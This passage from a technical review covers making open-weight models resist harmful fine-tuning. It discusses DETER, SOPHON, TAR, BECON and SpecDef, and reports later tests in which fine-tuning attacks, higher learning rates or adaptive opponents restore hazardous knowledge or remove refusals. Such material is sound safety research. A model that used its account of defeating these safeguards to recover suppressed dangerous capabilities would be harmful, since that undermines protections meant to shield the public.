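The extra optimiser states also take memory. Training Phi-1.5 used 33.3 gigabytes per processor with a shared state, 36.2 with DualOptim and 39.0 with DualOptim+. Storing the states as 8-bit numbers reduced DualOptim+'s memory use to 33.7 gigabytes, usually with little effect on the scores.

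When data is deleted in response to a privacy request, the optimiser's memory can still leak information about it. In *Shape of Memory*, Stewart (2026) found that, in a two-parameter problem, an optimiser's stored curvature kept traces of deleted data after the model's performance had recovered.

### Ascent during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi used separate optimiser states for DETER, their November 2026 method that filters medical text out of the pretraining corpus and takes an ascent step on some of that text after every 50 ordinary steps. They trained models of 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter.

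The ascent steps use the ordinary learning rate multiplied by a strength c, which was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. Most weights train with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of each weight matrix. The ordinary pretraining steps serve as the retain steps, so DETER needs no extra retain loss. Ascent increases compute by about 2%, and the second optimiser state increases the memory for parameters, gradients and optimiser states by between a third and a half.

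To measure tamper resistance, they fine-tuned each finished model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until its loss on unseen PubMed text matched that of a model pretrained without filtering. They tuned the attacker's learning rate separately for each model. The losses below were measured before this fine-tuning and are relative to the unfiltered model. General loss is on ordinary web text, and biology loss is on the correct answers to exam questions.

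| Parameters | Tokens to recover: filtering alone | Tokens to recover: DETER | General loss: filtering, DETER | Biology loss: filtering, DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | −0.03, +0.02 | +0.49, +1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | −0.02, +0.03 | +0.30, +0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | −0.02, +0.04 | +0.40, +0.70 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | −0.02, +0.01 | +0.44, +0.59 |

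At the largest size, recovery after DETER took about 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Compared with filtering, DETER raised general loss by 0.03, which increases perplexity by about 3%. Loss on biology rose more, although the added loss shrank from 0.52 in the smallest model to 0.15 in the largest. On medical questions, DETER raised the largest model's loss by 4.09 over the unfiltered model's, while filtering alone raised it by 1.27.

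Two alternatives gave much less resistance at this size. Token filtering, which hides individual medical words during pretraining, raised the number of tokens needed for recovery to 0.23 million. RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP benchmark, scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the target domain. Applying it to the filtered model raised the number to 0.15 million.

The larger models also received more ascent steps. At one per 50 ordinary steps, the smallest model had about 140 and the largest about 1,260, so the growth in resistance may come partly from longer training. However, more frequent ascent did not help at 113 million parameters. With an ascent step every 20 steps, at a strength chosen to keep general loss similar, a model of that size needed 2.77 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, slightly less than the 3.05 times for the usual schedule.

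### Strength, timing and what to suppress

At first, raising c makes the model harder to fine-tune while increasing general loss only a little. Beyond some value of c, general loss rises quickly and resistance to fine-tuning hardly improves. The best available trade-off between resistance and general loss improved with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi also delayed the first ascent step, keeping the number of ascent steps fixed and adjusting c to give similar general loss.

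| Parameters | Start of ascent | Recovery tokens, relative to filtering | Biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | beginning | 3.05 | +1.01 |
| 113 million | after 60% of pretraining | 3.67 | +1.18 |
| 224 million | beginning | 4.07 | +0.73 |
| 224 million | after 60% | 6.78 | +0.96 |
| 521 million | beginning | 13.53 | +0.70 |
| 521 million | after 60% | 16.01 | +1.02 |

Starting late gave more resistance but harmed biology performance more at every model size. At 521 million parameters, starting from the beginning gave about 85% as much resistance as starting late, so it seems the better trade-off at that size.

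At 113 million parameters, plain ascent gave a better compromise than six other losses, including truncated ascent, entropy maximisation and imitation of weaker models. This is surprising given the collapses seen in finished models, but the comparison used only one fine-tuning seed and tested each of the two entropy losses at only one strength, compared with four for plain ascent.

Other tests at 113 million parameters support combining filtering with ascent on whole documents. Ascent alone also increased resistance, but combining it with filtering gave a much better compromise. Restricting ascent to words that a classifier labelled medical somewhat reduced the damage to biology performance, but lowered the relative recovery cost from 3.05 to 2.43.

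### Shared states in DETER

Sharing the optimiser state made DETER far more destructive. The next table gives losses relative to the unfiltered model, with biology loss measured on research abstracts.

| Optimiser and parameters | State | General loss | Biology loss | PubMed loss | Recovery tokens, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 113 million | separate | −0.02 | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66 |
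| Muon, 113 million | shared | −0.01 | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62 |
| AdamW, 113 million | separate | +0.07 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93 |
| AdamW, 113 million | shared | +0.05 | +14.13 | +13.83 | 1.79 |
| AdamW, 224 million | separate | +0.09 | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35 |
| AdamW, 224 million | shared | +0.09 | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47 |

General loss barely changed, so a developer who tracked only that metric would have missed the severe damage to a neighbouring subject. PubMed loss was much higher with a shared optimiser state, but nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps, so it did not indicate durable suppression.

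A calculation for AdamW suggests one reason. Suppose a parameter's ascent gradients are constant and much larger than its retain gradients, with c = 2, one ascent step for every 50 retain steps, and decay factors of 0.9 for the average of gradients and 0.95 for the average of squared gradients. If ascent has its own optimiser state, each ascent step moves the parameter by 2η. If the state is shared, the ascent step moves it by only 0.9η, but the leftover ascent gradient moves it by another 5.1η during the retain steps that follow. Sharing the state therefore triples the total effect of ascent. DETER's experiments do not test this explanation directly. In a related test with AdamW, separating the averages of gradients while sharing the averages of squared gradients severely damaged general performance. Both therefore need to be separate, as in DualOptim's test with Adam.

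### Why ascent can work here

At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also applied ascent on the same documents after pretraining, with a KL penalty to protect retained text. At similar general loss, PubMed loss was about 0.24 higher than with filtering, and recovery took about 1.05 times as many tokens. With ascent during pretraining, PubMed loss was 10.87 higher than with filtering, and recovery took 13.5 times as many tokens. The timing of the ascent therefore makes a large difference, even with the same loss and documents.

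The schedule is one likely reason. With c = 5, an ascent step is about five times the size of an ordinary step, and 50 ordinary steps follow it, so ascent accounts for at most about a tenth of the total movement. Another possible reason is that the retain data are an entire pretraining corpus, which by the slope argument should protect against harmful changes better than a small retain set. DETER tests neither explanation directly.

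Glarou and Jaggi offer several conjectures of their own:

- Plain ascent may beat more prescriptive losses because it only opposes medical predictions and leaves ordinary pretraining to determine what replaces them.
- Early ascent may be less selective in small models because they have not yet formed separate representations for medicine and other subjects. Larger models may form them sooner.
- Filtering may matter more as models grow, because a large model could have room to learn medicine from unfiltered text despite the ascent.

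They did not examine the models' internal representations, which would be the natural way to test the second conjecture.

DETER also succeeds partly because it has an easier goal than imitating a retrained model. Filtering alone produces something close to the retrained model, and at 521 million parameters its PubMed loss was 0.23 above the unfiltered model's. DETER's loss was 11.10 above the unfiltered model's. That increase alone exceeds the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens (10.8), so ascent had clearly made the model worse than one that knows nothing about the domain.

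### Limits of the DETER results

All the experiments use medicine, so it is unclear whether the method works for dangerous knowledge. The largest model has only about a billion parameters. Each model comes from a single pretraining run, and the three fine-tuning seeds changed only the order of the attacker's data, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

The twentyfold ratio is imprecise. The attacker trained on 40,960 tokens per step, so the filtered model recovered after two or three steps. One more step would have lowered the ratio to about 15.

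Matching the unfiltered model's PubMed loss did not fully restore medical ability. At that point, the 521-million-parameter DETER model's loss on medical questions was 2.32 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.54 for filtering alone. The attack had also damaged its general knowledge more, with a loss on general questions 0.71 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.15 for filtering. In longer attacks on the two largest models, DETER remained more resistant than filtering on medical questions, but token filtering had matched it by the end.

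Recovery still took little training in absolute terms. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens, which is about 51 fine-tuning steps, or 0.01% of its pretraining tokens.

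## Training a model so that later fine-tuning on the domain is slow

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run gradient descent on the forget loss F and recover what earlier training suppressed. Most of the objectives described so far depend only on the model as released, so they do nothing directly to prevent this. DETER made recovery slower by applying ascent during pretraining, but its objective did not include recovery. Several other methods do include it, by training a model to perform poorly on the target domain even after someone else fine-tunes it there.

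### Putting the attacker's training into the objective

Suppose an attacker starts from the released parameters, θ₀ = θ, and takes K steps of size a on the forget loss:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − a∇F(θₖ)

The developer then minimises

R(θ) + ρG(θ_K)

where R is the retain loss and G is a forgetting loss such as −F. R measures the model as released, while G measures the model that the attacker ends up with. The developer simulates the attack, measures G at the end, updates θ and starts a new simulation from the updated model. The attacker is a second player with the opposite goal, so the weak guarantees for adversarial training apply here too.

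By the chain rule, the gradient of G(θ_K) with respect to θ is

(I − aH₀)(I − aH₁) … (I − aH_{K−1}) ∇G(θ_K)

where Hₖ is the Hessian of F at step k. Each factor describes how a small change in the parameters before a step carries over to the parameters after it. Computing the product means differentiating through the whole simulated run, which takes too much memory and computation for a large model. The usual first-order approximation drops the product and keeps only ∇G(θ_K). This amounts to assuming that the attacker would make the same changes to the parameters from any nearby starting point.

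The attacker's steps often cancel most of a change in the starting point. If F has curvature h along some parameter and ah = 0.1, moving the start by 1 moves the end point by only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, after 50 steps. The approximation assumes the end point also moves by 1, so it overestimates the effect of changes that fine-tuning would quickly undo. It is good in flatter directions, such as one with ah = 0.001, where the end point moves by about 0.95.

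In the earlier example with R = ½θ², F = ¼(θ − 1)², G = −F and ρ = 1, the exact minimum for ten simulated steps with a = 0.2 is at θ = −0.06. Training with the first-order approximation settles at θ = −0.21, where the retain loss is about ten times as high but the forget loss after the attack rises only from 0.034 to 0.045.

### Self-destructing models and SOPHON

This approach adapts meta-learning, which is usually used to find starting parameters from which a model learns new tasks quickly. In 2022, researchers reversed this aim to create "self-destructing models", whose starting parameters make one task hard to learn. They largely prevented a model based on BERT, an early language model, from learning to identify people's gender, without harming its ability to classify their professions.

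Their method used the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, which is gradient ascent on that loss at the end of a simulated attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that maximising cross-entropy this way can make training diverge.

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, met the same problem with image models and replaced the loss. Their method repeats three steps 800 times:

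1. Simulate 50 fine-tuning steps on the restricted data, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size.
2. Add up a suppression loss measured after each simulated step, then take one step to lower the total, using the first-order approximation.
3. Take one ordinary training step on the original data.

Deng and colleagues attribute the divergence in training to a gradient that grows as the model gets worse, although the main problem is that the gradient does not shrink. They tried two losses whose gradients shrink as the model gets worse, unlikelihood and the KL divergence from a uniform prediction. Unlikelihood requires labels and suppresses only the labelled task, while the KL loss requires no labels and suppresses every classification of the restricted images. A developer who wanted to block racial classification of faces but allow other uses would therefore choose unlikelihood.

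The main experiment tested whether an image classifier trained on ten easy ImageNet classes could be kept from learning CIFAR-10. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy as the whole network is fine-tuned. "Non-transferable" is an earlier method that makes the network fail on CIFAR-10 at release but does not simulate fine-tuning.

| Starting network | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
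| Random weights | 49.1% | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Original | 42.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| Non-transferable | 11.7% | 72.5% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 10.0% | 10.5% | 15.2% |

The non-transferable network appeared well protected after one epoch of fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the restricted domain had fully recovered by the twentieth. SOPHON kept accuracy on that domain near the 10% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the original classes fell from 99.6% to 96.2%.

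Deng's group also protected a diffusion model, which generates images by predicting and removing noise. Gradient ascent on squared error has the same problem as on cross-entropy, so they trained the model to predict zero noise on faces. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, its error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

An attacker with enough data can always discard the protected network and train from random weights, so SOPHON can at most remove the advantage of starting from a pretrained network. That advantage is modest for a small image classifier but enormous for a large language model, because few attackers could afford to repeat the language model's pretraining.

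### TAR and the shape of the attacker's loss curve

Tamirisa's group extended the idea to language models with TAR (tampering attack resistance). They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to turn its internal activations on hazardous text into fixed random vectors. This removed most of the hazardous knowledge from its answers, but fine-tuning easily restored it.

They then made 750 updates against simulated 64-step attacks. They measured the forgetting loss at several points during each attack, for example after every fourth step, to avoid simulating separate attacks of different lengths. The retain loss combined ordinary cross-entropy with the squared distance between the model's activations and its activations before this stage.

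The choice of forgetting loss mattered a great deal. With a capped version of negative cross-entropy, the attacker's loss rose sharply at the first simulated step but stayed low at later steps, so the attacker regained performance on the domain almost at once. When training maximised entropy instead, entropy eventually stayed high at every step of the simulated attack.

Part of the reason is probably that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one very large value at the start can raise the average over the path. Entropy is bounded, so its average gets close to the maximum only if it is high at nearly every point. The cap on cross-entropy should have weakened this effect, so it may not be the full explanation.

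The high entropy lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one 1,000-step attack on a model protected against biological misuse, entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. A model protected by an ordinary unlearning method recovered in under 20 steps.

The next table shows accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions before fine-tuning and the average accuracy afterwards across 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Random guessing would score 25%.

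| Safeguard | Biology: before, after | Chemistry: before, after | Cybersecurity: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5, 70.5 | 47.8, 47.8 | 46.4, 46.4 |
| RMU | 31.2, 64.9 | 27.5, 46.0 | 29.5, 42.2 |
| TAR | 28.1, 35.2 | 28.4, 27.1 | 23.6, 28.6 |

TAR resisted the attacks far better than RMU, but it reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In the biology experiment, lowering the weight on the forgetting loss from 4 to 1 raised MMLU accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised accuracy on hazardous knowledge after the attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

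The protection also depended on which attacks the developers had simulated. One kind of attack had broken an earlier version of TAR, restoring accuracy on the biology questions to 58.7%. After the developers added a short version of that attack to training, accuracy after the full attack was only 29.7%. This shows that developers can patch a known weakness, but suggests that unanticipated attacks may succeed.

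Users could still fine-tune the protected model for harmless purposes. Training on economics texts raised the biology-protected model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose by only two points. However, when TAR withstood an attack, the model usually lost much of its general ability as well. A user with a harmless purpose whose data happened to include hazardous text could therefore end up with a poor model.

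TAR was less effective at keeping the model refusing harmful requests. After fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model. The TAR model's score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What later tests found

Qi and colleagues found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software fault that had made the test attacks reuse data orders from training, and they revised their claims. With the fault corrected, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied after that.

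Another family of methods simulates a much shorter attack. Sharpness-aware unlearning minimises the forgetting loss at the worst point within a small distance r of the current parameters:

R(θ) + ρ · max over ‖d‖ ≤ r of G(θ + d)

In practice, d is usually a single step of length r along ∇G. If G is −F, an attacker would take this same step to lower the forget loss, so the method is close to the nested objective with K = 1. The method pushes the model towards a region where G changes little, so that small later changes to the model restore less of the lost ability.

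In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B models. They counted the fine-tuning steps needed to exceed 60% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, using several learning rates and three random seeds.

| Model | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
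| Unprotected | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| NPO | over 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | over 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | over 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, every protected model in the table appeared to resist fine-tuning. At the three higher rates, the model trained with TAR recovered within about 130 steps, and adding sharpness-aware training to NPO made little difference. Gradient difference delayed recovery about as long as TAR, although it doesn't simulate an attacker. Its average of 223 steps is unreliable because the standard deviation across seeds was 248. The models also started from different accuracies, so small differences in the table mean little.

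*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined refusals instead of hazardous knowledge. It tested 21 models, including a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by TAR, against nine kinds of attack, with 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Under its most damaging attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with harmful requests.

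According to one review, papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred. A developer usually tests one or a few learning rates, but an attacker can try many and keep the best result.

### Slowing fine-tuning through curvature

Simulated attacks cover only the attacks that the developer thought of. A different approach, called immunisation, tries to give the target-domain loss a shape that slows gradient descent in general. Much of this work uses the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest:

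κ = σ_max/σ_min

The largest curvature limits the learning rate, because steps much above 1/σ_max overshoot in the steepest direction. A step of that size makes slow progress in the flattest direction. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with step size 1/σ_max satisfies

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

where θ* is the minimum. After 100 steps, the factor (1 − 1/κ)^t is 0.00003 for κ = 10 and 0.905 for κ = 1,000. In the first case, the attacker must be very close to the minimum. In the second, the formula allows the attacker to have made almost no progress.

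This bound does not guarantee slow progress, because it is only an upper bound on the remaining distance. Suppose the loss has two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 0.001, and the model starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum in each. The condition number is 1,000. The initial loss is 0.5005, of which the steep parameter contributes 0.5. One gradient step of size 1 removes that contribution and leaves a loss of about 0.0005. The attacker has then removed 99.9% of the loss, even though the second parameter has barely moved.

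Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, worked out when immunisation is possible for linear models. In their setting, the developer releases a matrix θ that turns inputs into features, and the attacker trains only a linear predictor on those features, with squared error. The Hessian that the attacker faces is

θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

and the rows of X are the attacker's inputs. They call a model immunised if three conditions hold:

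- The condition number on the harmful task is much larger with the released features than with the raw inputs.
- The condition number on the original task is no larger than with the raw inputs.
- Performance on the original task stays about the same.

For example, suppose K is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1 for the harmful task and 1 and 4 for the original task, so both condition numbers are 4. If the released features double the first input, the harmful task's entries become 16 and 1, which raises its condition number to 16. The original task's entries become 4 and 4, which lowers its condition number to 1.

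If K were the same for both tasks, every choice of features would change both condition numbers equally, and immunisation would be impossible. More generally, Zheng and colleagues show that no features can maximise one condition number while minimising the other if both tasks' matrices have the same singular vectors in the same order. This seriously limits immunisation against dangerous knowledge, which often resembles harmless science.

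To find suitable features, they add two terms to the training objective. One lowers the condition number for the original task, and the other raises it for the harmful task by minimising

2 / (average squared singular value − smallest squared singular value)

A small enough gradient step on this term is guaranteed to increase the condition number if the smallest singular value is unique. The guarantee covers each term separately, so training on all of them together may not produce an immunised model. In experiments, the method worked on linear regression and image classification, and also on two kinds of deep image classifier, which the theory does not cover.

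### Adding small gradients near the released model

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, addressed the gap between a slow bound and slow training. They proved lower bounds on the loss that remains above its minimum after a given number of steps. For κ above 2 and learning rates in the usual range, the bound has the form

(1 − 1/κ)^(3t) × the initial gap − a weighted sum of the squared gradients along the path

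A large condition number κ keeps the first part high, but large gradients can make the second part cancel it. Fine-tuning is guaranteed to be slow only if κ is large and the gradients are small.

The two-parameter example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose the model starts 100 units from the minimum along the flat direction and exactly at the minimum along the steep one. The loss is 5, but the gradient is only 0.1. After 100 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, the loss is still 4.1. If the same initial loss came from the steep direction, the gradient would be about 3.2 and a single step would reduce the loss to zero.

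The resulting method, BECON, adds two kinds of term to ordinary safety training. The plateau term uses a simulated attack of one step:

θ′ = θ − r∇F(θ)/‖∇F(θ)‖

The method penalises F(θ) − F(θ′), the amount by which the step from θ to θ′ would lower the forget loss F. For a small step length r, this is approximately r‖∇F‖, so the penalty encourages small gradients. It gives more weight to the harmful examples whose losses change most.

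Computing the full Hessian of a language model is impractical, so the curvature terms use an estimate of κ. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and calculates a gradient for each group. The longest of these gradients gives a lower bound on the largest estimated curvature, and the shortest gives an upper bound on the smallest non-zero one. Training lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest.

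Making one gradient larger conflicts with the plateau term, which is meant to keep gradients small. The reward for a larger gradient also has no obvious upper limit, so this part of the objective could diverge, as plain gradient ascent does, if its weight were too high.

An ablation suggests that the plateau matters more. Nguyen's group fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. They then gave the model malicious prompts and measured the harmful score, the percentage of its replies that a moderation model flagged.

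| Safety training | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 |
| With curvature terms only | 20.1 |
| With plateau term only | 10.4 |
| BECON (both) | 3.7 |

In this setting, a company offers fine-tuning as a service and controls how it runs. BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of nine model-task combinations. Attackers who download the model can train on harmful data alone for as long as they like, and the protection against them was temporary. The next table includes RepNoise, an earlier method that pushes the internal representations of harmful text towards random noise.

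| Epochs of harmful fine-tuning | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON was by far the best of the three methods after short attacks, but RepNoise was better at 20 and 50 epochs, and all three had similar harmful scores by 100 epochs. Raising the learning rate fivefold increased BECON's harmful score after five epochs from 1.0 to 34.3. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

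BECON lowered the released model's scores on two common-sense and science benchmarks by about four points each, left its MMLU score almost unchanged and raised its score on a truthfulness test by nearly four points. Users with harmless purposes could still fine-tune the model, but after fine-tuning it scored 16.0% on school mathematics, compared with 18.2% for the unprotected model.

The final experiment added BECON's terms to NPO to make Zephyr-7B forget hazardous biology. Three epochs of fine-tuning on the forgotten material raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 26% to 51% for the model trained with NPO alone, while the model trained with BECON stayed at 26%. When the attacker used 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON. These attacks were short, so they don't show that the protection lasts longer for unlearning than it did for refusals.

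The theory behind BECON assumes a loss that curves upwards everywhere and an attacker who uses the full gradient at every step. Neither assumption holds for a language model trained on random batches, so the bounds motivate the method but don't guarantee its results.

### Why slow convergence does not provide security

Rosati and colleagues asked in February 2026 whether any method of this kind could stop a determined attacker. They considered three ways to slow gradient descent: trap it in a bad local minimum, start it far from a good solution, or increase the largest curvature of the loss. They ruled out the first because bad minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and the second because pretrained models already start close to solutions for most tasks.

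SpecDef greatly enlarges the strongest directions of some weight matrices and compensates for the change so that the model's predictions stay the same. This makes the loss curvature so large that any learning rate small enough to be stable is too small to have any effect. With an enlargement factor of 10,000, fine-tuning an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B model broke it at every learning rate tested. The enlargement itself changed benchmark scores by no more than about one point, even at a factor of a billion.

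SpecDef slows training on all data, so users with harmless purposes can't fine-tune the model either. Zheng's and Nguyen's groups tried to avoid this by slowing training only on the chosen domain.

Rosati and colleagues prove that any method that raises curvature without changing predictions can raise it without limit only by altering the weight matrices. The proof assumes restrictions on the size of the inputs and the steepness of the network's other components. They also prove that an opponent who understands the defence can restore fast training with extra work that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The developer can enlarge the weights further, but the opponent's extra work grows only with the logarithm of the enlargement. Against the strongest defence in a test on a small language model, the opponent had to train about ten times as many parameters, and each step took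 less than three times as long.

They conclude that any defence that works by slowing convergence has this weakness. For methods such as TAR and BECON, which change the model's predictions, this conclusion is less secure than the theorem because it depends on their argument that bad minima and distant starting points cannot provide lasting protection. They support that argument with earlier research but do not prove it. However, the fine-tuning tests on TAR and BECON also support the conclusion.

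Rosati and colleagues still see a use for these methods in safety, which concerns accidents, as distinct from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally remove a model's refusals, and slower convergence makes this less likely. It may also deter attackers with little skill or money, but Rosati and colleagues do not expect it to stop a state that wants to develop weapons. For security, they suggest investigating other approaches, such as hardware that verifies what software is running and encryption that limits what a user can do with a model.
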